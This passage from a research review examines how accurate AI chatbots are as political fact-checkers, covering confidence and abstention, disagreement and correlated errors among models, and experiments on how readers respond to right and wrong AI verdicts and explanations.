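"Confidence" here means the share of claims that received a definite verdict. Qazi and colleagues chose this measure because they consider stated percentages unreliable and token probabilities poorly suited to free-form answers. The measure counts "probably false" as an abstention, so a model that hedges correctly scores the same as one that refuses to answer. It also depends on the instructions. Small models gave definite verdicts on many more claims when told to act as fact-checkers, though they were probably no surer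 of the facts.

Qazi and colleagues compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which less competent people overestimate their ability and more competent people underestimate theirs. The comparison is loose because the models never estimated their ability. A model that gives a verdict on 40% of claims and gets 89% of those right is too cautious only if it would also have done well on the claims it declined, rather than guessing.

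The trade-off between ruling on more claims and being accurate may not be inevitable either. OpenAI's o1-preview, the only reasoning model in the study, ruled on 72% of claims and got 84% of those right. At November 2024 prices, it cost $88.75 per 1,000 claims, compared with $2.22 for GPT-4o. All nine models are now old, and the claims date from June 2023 or earlier, so the study is better evidence of how a small model can mislead its users than of how cautious current chatbots are.

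### Five newer models and 997 claims

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026) reports a test from the summer of 2026 in which five newer models judged 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, which runs a fact-checking service. Jordanov is Lenz's chief executive, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that people shouldn't rely on a single chatbot. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search. Each had to choose one of five labels, from True to False, and rate its confidence from 1 to 10.

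All five gave the same label on 365 of the 997 claims with usable answers, or 37%. The headline figure is therefore that top models disagree on 63% of claims, but most of these disagreements were small:

| Largest gap between any two models | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 365 | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 400 | 40% |
| Two steps, such as True and Mixed | 123 | 12% |
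| Three steps, such as True and Mostly False | 75 | 8% |
| True and False | 34 | 3% |

On the 173 political claims, the models disagreed by at least two steps 25% of the time, close to the 23% for all claims. Averaged over all ten pairs of models, two models chose the same label about 63% of the time. Any two of the three professional fact-checkers recruited by Allen and colleagues agreed about as often. The scales and material were different, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that some of the disagreement comes from the task.

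The study has no reference labels, so it can't measure accuracy directly, but it gives a minimum error rate if each claim has exactly one correct label. If that label is always the one models chose most often, about 23% of all verdicts were wrong. The true figure could be much higher, since the most common answer will sometimes be wrong. It would be lower if a claim can deserve either of two neighbouring labels.

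The models rated their confidence at 9 or 10 for 76% of their answers. But the lowest of the five models' ratings on a claim did predict disagreement among them. When every model gave at least 9, their verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims, compared with 54% when at least one model gave 6 or less. Part of the reason is that the models were most confident when they answered True or False. They gave a 9 or 10 to 92% of their True answers and 84% of their False ones, but to only about half of those in between, where small differences of judgement change the label.

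A person who asks one chatbot sees only one of the five ratings, and the models use the scale differently. Gemini rated 69% of its answers 10, while Claude rated 18% of its answers 10. Gemini also rated 24 answers 1, the lowest possible confidence, and none from 2 to 7. All 24 were unqualified verdicts of True or False, and the published totals imply that the five models differed by two steps or more on at most three of those claims. Gemini may have used 1 as a probability, meaning complete certainty. Without these claims, the 54% would rise to more than 60%, so the lowest of the five ratings probably predicts disagreement better than the study reports.

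A more serious objection is that the models could not abstain. Jordanov and colleagues defined Mixed as a claim with both accurate and inaccurate elements, so a model that found no good evidence had no correct label to choose. Some of the disagreement may come from models guessing differently on claims where they would otherwise have abstained. Jordanov and colleagues reply that models differ in how readily they give a verdict, that a refusal gives the user no result, and that a model could express doubt through its confidence rating. The first point is a good reason to report abstentions separately. The second is doubtful, because it is useful for someone about to share a claim to know that it lacks support.

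Even when required to choose an answer, Claude Fable 5 returned no valid answer on 145 claims because of refusals and technical failures. The researchers used an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to fill in nearly all of them, so about a seventh of the answers listed under Claude Fable 5 came from a different model.

### Asking the same question every day

One chatbot can also give conflicting answers to the same question. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria, including consistency, which meant giving materially the same answer over time and however the user worded the question.

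Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. In a handful of cases, the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and in one of these a model abandoned a coherent answer. More often, they presented outdated information as current, or described rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Some also varied in how openly they attributed claims to sources.

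Ten weeks of daily questions would produce 1,540 answers from each chatbot, but on only 22 subjects. The test is therefore much better at detecting changes in an answer than at estimating how often chatbots are right about politics in general. Sometimes an answer should change. If the government alters a benefit halfway through the test, a chatbot that keeps giving the old figure is wrong, even though its answers are consistent.

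Asking an AI system the same question more than once can still reveal doubt, at least when nothing has happened in between that could change the answer. Grok gave opposite verdicts on the same airport video within a minute, so anyone who saw both replies had good reason to distrust either one, but someone who asked only once would have had no warning.

An AI model can give the same answer consistently and still be wrong. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, drawing 50 answers to each question in a given test. In one set of results on the science questions, the model gave the same answer about 80% of the time or more in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. A model can repeat a mistake because it has learned a bad rule of thumb or because it prefers whichever option comes first.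 Ding concludes that consistency is a usable sign of correctness only under some conditions. Political claims are usually easier than these questions, but a model that has learned a false story from its training data would repeat the error just as consistently.

### What agreement between models proves

Trusting a verdict that several models share seems safer than relying on one model, but how much safer depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each judge claims true or false, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of claims. If instead the same false reports mislead all three on 10% of claims, and their errors on the rest are independent, all three are wrong on about 10.1% of claims, even though each is still right 80% of the time overall.

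| | Independent errors | Shared errors on 10% of claims |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 63.2% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| All three agree | 52.0% | 73.3% |
| Unanimous verdicts that are right | 98.5% | 86.2% |
| Majority verdicts that are right | 89.6% | 86.9% |

The models with shared errors agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Their unanimous verdicts are right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for a single model's verdicts. A reader who assumed the models' errors were independent would expect about one unanimous verdict in 65 to be wrong, but about one in seven is.

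Real models do share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models using two large collections of test results. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict in at least 97.5% of pairs. Models with shared characteristics made more similar errors, as one would expect from similar training. More surprisingly, more accurate models also made more similar errors. The mistakes that remain as models improve may therefore overlap more.

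Taking a majority vote among AI models helps less when they make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but voting offered no way to identify which one. The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because a user doesn't know in advance which model will be best. The questions also had several wrong options, whereas a true-or-false verdict has only one.

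Web search could make different models' errors more or less alike. Two models with different training may both find the correct government report, or both find the same mistaken news story. When Grok and Perplexity agree on X, for example, they may have read the same page. Checking which sources the models used, and whether those sources are independent, is more informative than counting how many models agree.

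### How many claims to leave undecided

A developer who has a useful confidence signal can tell the system to stay silent when its confidence is low. *Calibrated Selective Fact-Checking via Evidence Chain Evaluation* (2026) treats fact-checking as this kind of trade, in which ruling on fewer claims can mean making fewer mistakes on those that remain. The share of claims that get a verdict is the system's coverage. The checker that gives either 98% or 78% confidence has two obvious settings for a set of 100 claims:

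| Rule | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every verdict | 90% | 80 | 10 | 89% |
| Publish only at 98% confidence | 50% | 49 | 1 | 98% |

The stricter rule removes nine errors but also 31 correct verdicts. It is worth adopting if a wrong verdict does more than about 3.4 times (31 ÷ 9) as much harm as a right one does good. That ratio of harm to good may differ between kinds of error, so a platform that hides posts might require more confidence before calling a politician's claim false than before calling it true.

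Such a rule works only if the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a platform considers an error four times as harmful as a correct verdict is useful, and therefore publishes any verdict with a confidence above 80%. If it used the system that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, it would publish all 100 verdicts. It would take 120 correct verdicts to make up for the 30 errors, and the platform would have only 70.

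The same arithmetic gives a fairer comparison of the models that Saju and colleagues tested. Llama 3.1 8B judged more claims correctly than GPT-4o did (57% against 42%), but it also judged more wrongly (about 32% against 15%). Llama was right on 15 percentage points more of the claims and wrong on about 17 points more, so GPT-4o is the better checker if a wrong verdict does at least as much harm as a right one does good.

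An accuracy score can mislead if it simply rewards abstention. Qazi and colleagues report an "abstention-friendly accuracy", which counts every abstention as a success. o1-preview scored 88% on it, but a program that never ruled on anything would score 100%. Developers therefore need to report accuracy together with coverage, the share of claims the system rules on, preferably at several confidence thresholds, so that people can see how much coverage they gave up for higher accuracy.

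Abstention also affects some people more than others. When Qazi and colleagues compared 1,000 claims about richer countries with 1,000 about poorer ones, most of the larger models gave definite verdicts 22% to 28% less often on those about poorer countries. The models may well have been right to decline if they knew less about those places. But using the same confidence threshold everywhere would then leave people there with fewer verdicts, including on claims that local fact-checkers had already settled.

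## How readers respond to right and wrong AI verdicts

An AI verdict has little effect, good or bad, if nobody believes it. Researchers usually measure this by asking people how much they believe or trust a headline, and comparing the answers with and without a verdict. They need to analyse right and wrong verdicts separately, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose belief in true headlines rises by 10 points after a right verdict and falls by 10 after a wrong one. If the AI is right half the time, the average change is zero, even though readers followed the verdict in both cases.

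Many studies also report discernment, the share of true headlines that people believe minus the share of false ones they believe. Readers who believe 60% of true headlines and 35% of false ones have a discernment of 25 points. If a fact-check lowered both shares by 10 points, readers would be more sceptical, but their discernment would still be 25 points.

Most experiments show every participant the AI's verdict, whereas chatbot users have to ask for one. Some researchers therefore give participants a button that reveals the verdict. They can then see who wants the verdict, but not how it affected them, because people who click may already differ from people who don't.

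### ChatGPT 3.5 and forty headlines

In 2023, DeVerna and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind, testing ChatGPT 3.5 on 40 political headlines. They asked some of the 2,159 American participants whether they believed each headline, and the others whether they would share it. Some participants saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, some could click to see it, some saw a fact-check written by a person, and a control group saw only the headlines.

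| What participants saw | Change in belief discernment | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's answer every time | −4.5 points | −10.0 to +0.9 |
| ChatGPT's answer on request | −0.3 points | −5.5 to +5.0 |
| Human fact-check every time | +18.1 points | +12.0 to +24.0 |

ChatGPT's answers produced no gain. Readers' belief in a true headline fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT called it false, and their belief in a false headline rose by 9.12 points when ChatGPT was unsure about it, though the second figure comes from only two headlines.

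ChatGPT's poor record on true headlines probably explains most of its failure to help readers. The human fact-checks confirmed all 20 true headlines, and most of their benefit came from raising belief in those headlines by 15.6 points. ChatGPT confirmed only three (15%) and wrongly called 20% false, which lowered belief in those by 12.75 points. If its confirmations were as convincing as the human ones and its unsure answers had no effect, average belief in true headlines would change by 15% × 15.6 − 20% × 12.75, or about −0.2 points.

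Even the human fact-checks lowered belief in false headlines by only 2.4 points. ChatGPT called 90% of these headlines false and was unsure about the rest, so its verdicts should have lowered belief by 90% × 2.4 − 10% × 9.12, or about 1.3 points. Altogether, discernment should have risen by about 1 point, 17 points less than with the human fact-checks. The actual gap was 22.6 points. On these assumptions, ChatGPT's accuracy explains about three-quarters of the gap, and chance could explain the rest.

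The experiment can't show whether people prefer human fact-checkers to machines. DeVerna and colleagues told participants when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, but not when a human had written it. The human fact-checks also began by stating flatly that the claim was true or false, and commented on the publisher's reputation. At reviewers' request, the researchers added the human fact-checks a year after testing the other conditions, when the news was older.

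The rise in belief after an unsure answer is harder to explain. ChatGPT labeled 22 of the 40 headlines false, so participants may have taken an unsure answer as mild approval. Of the 15 headlines that got an unsure answer, 13 were true, so guessing that such a headline was true would usually have been right, but participants had no way of knowing that.

Among participants who could click a button to see ChatGPT's answers, about half looked at nearly every one (37 of 40 on average), and the rest looked at seven or eight. People were 29 points more likely to believe a false headline that ChatGPT had correctly called false when they had chosen to see its answer than when they had not. Being told that a headline is false is unlikely to make so many people believe it. More likely, the people who clicked most were more credulous, or people clicked on headlines they already believed. For true headlines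 that ChatGPT called false, however, belief was 17 points lower among those who looked, which suggests that they followed its mistakes but doesn't prove it.

### Two bots with opposite politics

He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested two much more accurate AI checkers on 705 Americans. They built both bots from GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and gave them web search. One searched left-leaning outlets and took a left-leaning point of view, while the other searched right-leaning outlets and took a right-leaning point of view. Both also had to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible. Each bot began its answer with "true", "false" or "unverifiable", and participants could then ask as many questions as they liked.

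In the first study, 412 people rated their trust in eight recent political headlines on a five-point scale. They then questioned a left-leaning bot about four of the headlines and a right-leaning bot about the other four, and rated each headline again. In the second study, 293 people chose one of the bots and used it for all eight. Depending on the study, the left-leaning bot correctly labelled 88% to 91% of true headlines and 90% to 91% of false ones. The right-leaning bot correctly labelled 80% to 86% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones.

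| Headline | Bot's verdict | Change in trust, study 1 | Change in trust, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | "True" (right) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | "False" (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | "Unverifiable" | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | "False" (right) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | "True" (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | "Unverifiable" | −0.49 | −0.66 |

When a headline was true, a wrong verdict changed people's trust in it about as much as a right one did, but when a headline was false, the wrong verdict had less effect. In the first study, calling a false headline true raised trust a little over half as much as calling it false lowered trust, and in the second, about a third as much. Participants already trusted false headlines less, so perhaps some had good reasons for doubt that the bot didn't overcome.

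These figures may overstate how easily people change their minds. Everyone had to talk to the bot before rating the same headline again, and some may have felt that the researchers expected a different answer. No group rated the headlines twice without a bot, so we don't know how much the ratings would have changed anyway. The bots also probably made their mistakes on unusually confusing headlines, where readers had less information to judge by.

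He and colleagues suggest that their bots helped people more than ChatGPT 3.5 did because the bots could search the web, the headlines were recent and participants could talk to the bots instead of reading a screenshot. Web search is probably the most important reason, since a checker that confirms more than 80% of true headlines can raise trust in them far more often than one that confirms 15%. In both experiments, wrong verdicts misled people.

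The studies differ on how readers respond when the AI is undecided. A verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines in both of the newer studies, whereas ChatGPT's unsure answers raised belief in them. ChatGPT often wrote that a story was possible but that it had no information. A bot that has searched the web and found no support gives readers more reason to doubt the headline. But "unverifiable" also lowered trust in true headlines in the first study, so a bot that abstains can still harm a truthful speaker.

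### The accuracy at which harm equals good

The trust figures make it possible to estimate how accurate a checker has to be before it does more good than harm. Leave "unverifiable" verdicts aside, and let *a* be the share of true headlines that the bot labels correctly. In the first study, the average change in trust in true headlines would be:

0.93*a* − 0.96(1 − *a*)

For true headlines, the average change in trust is zero when the AI's accuracy, *a*, is 0.96 / (0.93 + 0.96), or about 51%. For false headlines, where a fall in trust is the good outcome, the break-even accuracy is 0.45 / (0.78 + 0.45), or about 37%. The figures from the second study are lower, at about 48% and 24%.

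The bots that He and colleagues tested were far above these levels. A bot that was right on 85% of true headlines would have raised average trust in them by 0.65 points, even if it had called the rest of them false. ChatGPT 3.5 was below the break-even point for true headlines, since only three of its seven definite verdicts on them (43%) were right. GPT-5.4 mini recognised 52% of PolitiFact's true or mostly true claims, which is close to the break-even point. If readers responded to it as they did to these bots, its verdicts would raise trust in about half of true claims and lower it in the other half, leaving average trust almost unchanged.

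Breaking even is a low standard, because a politician whose accurate statement loses a point of trust doesn't benefit when someone else's statement gains one. A checker also has to do well on both true and false headlines. One that called everything false would be right about every false headline, but it would lower trust in true headlines by 0.96 and in false ones by only 0.78, so readers would be slightly worse at telling them apart.

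The same method gives the absurd result that a bot that called every headline true would improve readers' judgement, because it would raise trust in true headlines by 0.93 and in false ones by only 0.45. In practice, people would presumably stop listening to a bot that never said "false". The method assumes that readers respond to each verdict in the same way however accurate the bot is, which is reasonable near the accuracy in the experiment but much less so far below it.

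### Doubts about machines and faith in their neutrality

Psychologists have found that people sometimes reject a computer's advice when they would do better to take it, which is called algorithm aversion. People also sometimes trust a computer too much, which is called algorithm appreciation. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) trace the first term to Dietvorst and colleagues in 2015 and the second to Logg and colleagues in 2019 in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*

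Some findings about news look like aversion to AI. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that labeling headlines as AI-generated made people doubt them, even when the headlines were true or written by humans, because readers assumed that AI had done all the work. However, people who doubt AI-written headlines may still trust AI to check other headlines. *Journalistic interventions matter* (2024) surveyed 1,003 American adults, who rated labels from professional fact-checkers as more effective than labels from algorithms. These ratings measure which labels people think work, and the labels may affect their own beliefs differently.

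One reason to expect people to trust AI verdicts is the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people assume that a machine is objective and accurate. A machine has no party membership and no career to protect, so its verdict can seem fairer than a journalist's. *When an AI Says It Is False* (Liao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reactions to AI and human fact-checkers, and also varied the explanation for the verdict. Penn State, where some of the research took place, reports that participants thought AI was objective but lacked human judgement. These two beliefs cancelled out, so participants trusted AI and human fact-checkers about equally.

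People's belief that AI is neutral should matter most when they dislike its verdict. People tend to accept corrections that suit their side and find fault with those that don't, which is called motivated reasoning. Chung, Moon and Jones-Jang (2023) studied this in an experiment with 645 Americans, reported in *AI as an Apolitical Referee*. Each participant read a social media post with misinformation about Democrats or Republicans, followed by a correction attributed to human experts, AI, a crowd of users, or experts working with AI.

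Participants found a correction less credible when it cleared the opposing party of a false accusation. According to the Institute for Public Relations' summary of the study, this bias was significantly weaker when the correction appeared to come from AI or a crowd, but remained when it came from human experts. Participants still trusted the experts most overall. In *How Can We Fight Partisan Biases in the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, Moon, Chung and Jones-Jang (2023) also found that AI labels reduced motivated reasoning, in their case about health.

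More recent work suggests that knowing AI was involved in a fact-check makes little difference to its effect. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 people, telling some that AI had written a fact-check or had automatically retrieved one written by a human. The fact-checks still improved discernment, even among people who did not already view AI favourably. In some cases, Republicans also saw less political bias in a fact-check when they knew that AI had been involved. But neither kind of fact-check significantly changed how participants felt about the politician or how competent they thought he or she was.

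### Republicans, Democrats and like-minded bots

If Republicans distrust fact-checkers because they see them as liberal journalists, they might be more receptive to AI. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement*, tested this with 1,450 Republicans on a simulated social media site. They saw posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false. Some posts had a label from AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes, and Hegemann recorded whether people reacted, commented or reposted.

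AI labels reduced engagement with false posts more reliably than other labels did, and labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. But the effects were small. Overall, labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points from 57.5%, preventing about one engagement in 32. Engagement is also an uncertain sign of belief, since people comment on posts they think are false and scroll past posts they agree with.

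Another study seems to show the opposite. Guohou Shan, Jason Thatcher and Sunil Wattal ran two experiments with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checks reduced belief in false news more than human fact-checks did, but mainly among progressives, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026). Conservatives responded about equally to both and paid more attention to the news source's reputation.

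The two results can be reconciled because the studies measured different responses at different times. Shan and his co-authors used news from 2020 and 2022, much of it from before ChatGPT, and measured belief and willingness to engage among conservatives in two countries. Hegemann measured clicks among Republicans in 2025, when many more people had used AI. Hegemann also cites a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, so attitudes may have changed. People on the right did not respond worse to AI than to human fact-checkers in either of the two newer studies. The evidence that they respond better is weak, and people may react differently to a bot with a political reputation, such as Grok, than to an anonymous "AI" label.

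People prefer a checker that shares their politics. When He and colleagues let participants choose a bot, 89% of liberals and three-quarters of moderates picked the left-leaning one, while 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. The researchers described each bot only by the news outlets it would use, so the choice may partly reflect which outlets people knew or respected.

Once people were using a bot, its politics had little influence on them. In the first study, where participants used both bots, a right verdict on a true headline raised their trust in the headline slightly more when the bot shared their politics, but He and colleagues call the difference negligible. The bot's politics mattered more when a true headline was far from the reader's views. Trust in such headlines rose less if the reader thought the bot was politically distant too, and more if the bot seemed moderate.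 The bot's lean made no such difference for false headlines. *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about fact-checkers with a known lean, in an experiment with 216 people.

A like-minded bot may therefore do more harm because of its sources than because readers are more willing to believe it. The right-leaning bot mislabelled or failed to verify more true headlines than the left-leaning one, and readers who chose it received more of those verdicts. Those readers would have been nearly as willing to believe the left-leaning bot.

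### What people tell pollsters

In polls, few people say they would believe something just because an AI system said it. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) asked 1,036 American adults in July and August how likely they were to consider information factual if it had various kinds of support.

| Support for the information | Extremely or very likely | Not too or not at all likely |
|---|---|---|
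| Scientists verified it | 49% | 16% |
| Federal agencies verified it | 19% | 35% |
| The media verified it | 17% | 42% |
| Most people think it is true | 11% | 51% |
| An AI bot or agent verified it | 9% | 66% |

Only 7% of respondents said they had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in what chatbots tell them about the government, the lowest figure for any of 15 sources. But Americans who doubt AI often doubt other sources too. When AP-NORC asked how often various kinds of information are based on fact, 16% said "always" or "often" for the results of AI chat programs and 18% for reporting from the media.

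Estimates of how many people use AI to check political claims depend heavily on how the question is asked. In the AP-NORC poll, 4% said they would go first to a chatbot to check news about the midterm elections. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 American adults, found that 24% use chatbots to fact-check something they saw or heard, while 56% never use them to learn about politics. Yet in a Rainey Center poll reported by the newsletter Anchor Change, only 9% of voters said they had ever used AI to help them learn about politics or make a decision as a voter. Verasight asked people why they use chatbots and listed "never" as one of the answers, which may have encouraged people to pick a reason.

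The low figures also leave out people who come across AI verdicts without looking for them. In the AP-NORC poll, 37% would check election news with an internet search, and search engines now often put an AI answer above the links. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, from a research centre at Oxford, found that half of the people who had seen such answers trusted them, although many said they checked the answers elsewhere on subjects such as health and politics.

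International surveys similarly show low use and divided trust. When the Reuters Institute asked in 2025 where people would go to check a doubtful story, 9% named an AI chatbot and 38% a news source they trusted, according to Press Gazette. The Reuters Institute's *How the public checks information it thinks might be wrong* reports that adults under 35 were much more likely than older people to name a chatbot, and that people on the political right were less likely than others to name a fact-checking site. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, including 44% of those who use chatbots and 17% of those who don't. A third of those who get news from chatbots ask them whether a source is reliable.

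Using a chatbot may make people trust it, or people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to use them. Distrust does keep some people away. The Pew Research Center found in 2026 that 45% of Americans who don't use chatbots gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason. In its 2025 survey, about half of those who got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, and only 24% found it easy to tell what was true.

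People's stated views of a fact-checker are also a poor guide to how they will respond to it. Glauser (2026), in *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, describes a study led by Cameron Martel of more than 14,000 Americans. Warning labels from fact-checkers reduced the sharing of false headlines by roughly 25% overall, and by more than 16% among people with little trust in fact-checkers. Glauser notes that researchers know far less about attitudes to AI fact-checks, but the results of Chae and Tewksbury suggest that people who aren't keen on AI respond to its verdicts too.

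### Too much trust or too little

Over-reliance is the better-supported problem among people who see an AI verdict. In both studies by He and colleagues, readers followed wrong verdicts on true headlines about as much as right ones. The strongest evidence on why this happens comes from outside politics. Jones and colleagues gave people questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, hard enough that people in a pretest got only 47% right when choosing between two answers. Participants then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant argued for the right answer on all, half or none of the first four, and the researchers measured how far people followed it on the fifth.

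Participants soon adjusted to an assistant's reliability when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. A consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, and the researchers concluded that an assistant's record made no difference. Trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. In a further experiment, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, the reverse of algorithm aversion.

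Like the participants who received no feedback, people who ask a chatbot about a political claim, such as a budget figure, rarely learn whether the answer was right. They may be harder to persuade, though, because they have loyalties and prior beliefs about politics that people mostly lack about a physics puzzle. The assistants in the experiment also tried to win an argument, which a fact-checking bot normally doesn't do.

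Readers can over-rely on AI in this sense and still be reasoning sensibly. Suppose a reader thinks a headline is as likely to be true as false, and knows that a bot is right 85% of the time on both true and false headlines. If the bot labels the headline false, the reader should put the chance that it's true at 15%, even if the bot is wrong in this case. Simply telling people to trust AI less would make them reject more right verdicts than wrong ones.

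The evidence that people rely too little on AI verdicts is stronger for those who never ask for one. The two-thirds of Americans who wouldn't give much weight to an AI bot's verification may be missing verdicts that are mostly right, although a poll can't show that they would reject a particular verdict after reading it. Among people who do read verdicts, the clearest sign of under-reliance is that they give too little credit to correct ones that favour the other political side. In the experiment by Chung and colleagues, participants did this less with AI than with human experts.

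## Whether explanations, evidence and debate help readers catch errors

To reject an AI's wrong verdicts without also rejecting its right ones, readers need accompanying information that looks different when the verdict is wrong. Chatbots already give reasons and links to sources, and researchers have also tried extracts from the sources, statements of doubt and arguments for both sides. Studies need to analyse right and wrong verdicts separately, because if the AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept every verdict will raise their average accuracy even though they catch none of its errors.

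### A paragraph of reasons

An explanation should help readers catch errors because they can reject a verdict if the reasons for it are weak. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 80 people, who each judged 20 claims as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. One group saw only the claims. Three other groups also saw ten Wikipedia passages for each claim, a short explanation from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) that included its verdict, or both. A fifth group saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and one that it was false. ChatGPT was given the same passages, and its verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

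| What people saw | Their accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Their accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Overall, people judged claims about as accurately with ChatGPT's explanation (74%) as with the passages (73%), and took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy was only 35%, worse than random guessing. Accuracy on these claims was 43% among people who saw both the explanation and the passages, but the difference could be due to chance, since each group had only 16 people. Using both also took longer than using the passages alone. Someone who always copied ChatGPT's verdict would have been right 78% of the time, slightly more often than the people who read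 its explanations.

When people did catch a wrong explanation, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and is buried in New York, but then explained that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in the Bronx.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a similar pattern among 1,626 people, who judged whether reviews were positive or answered questions from the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong, and people who saw explanations did no better overall than those who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Earlier studies had seemed to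 show that explanations helped, but in the ones Bansal and colleagues reviewed, the AI was so much better than the people that it would have done better alone.

### Explanations that are cheap to check

People may accept bad explanations because checking them is too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of checking the AI or doing the task themselves against the ease of accepting its answer. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

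Researchers ran five experiments with 731 people to test whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. Participants had to find which of four possible exits a maze led to. A simulated AI named an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Seeing the route made no difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, it made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, because checking the route was much easier than solving the maze. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers made the explanation easier to check or paid more for right answers.

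Written explanations rarely make an error as visible as a line through the wall of a maze. When Si and colleagues had ChatGPT defend a false claim about the baseball manager Joe Torre, it wrote that he ranks third in career wins, when he ranks fifth. A reader can't spot the mistake from the sentence alone and has to look up the ranking, so the explanation saves no work. The contradiction about Hughes's grave was easier to catch because, as with the maze, a reader could find it without leaving the page. A fact-check that put the decisive sentence from a source next to the words it contradicts would also be easy to check, provided the quotation was genuine.

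### Evidence without a conclusion

Showing people evidence without the AI's reasoning leaves them to draw their own conclusion. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly taken from three articles about wildlife conservation. The researchers had made 30% of the answers wrong on purpose. Participants could open the full article, three paragraphs that a search program had picked from it, or an explanation from another AI. The published averages imply roughly these results:

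| Supporting information | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Seconds per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 74% | 46 |
| Three extracts | 84% | 81% | 33 |
| AI explanation | 98% | 40% | 25 |

Total accuracy ranged only from 81% to 86%, so it would not have revealed the problem by itself. People with AI explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, although only 70% were right. Those with extracts accepted 64.7%, slightly too few, perhaps because three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm some answers.

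The 40% figure probably makes AI explanations look worse than they usually are. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes objected anyway, and an AI told to look for mistakes would presumably have objected more often.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested evidence on the cases where an AI checker most needs help. The checker judged sentences that Google's Gemini had written for users, ruling on each one 50 times. Its confidence was the share of usable rulings that agreed with the most common one. It was right about 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, while people working alone were right about 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and people did better.

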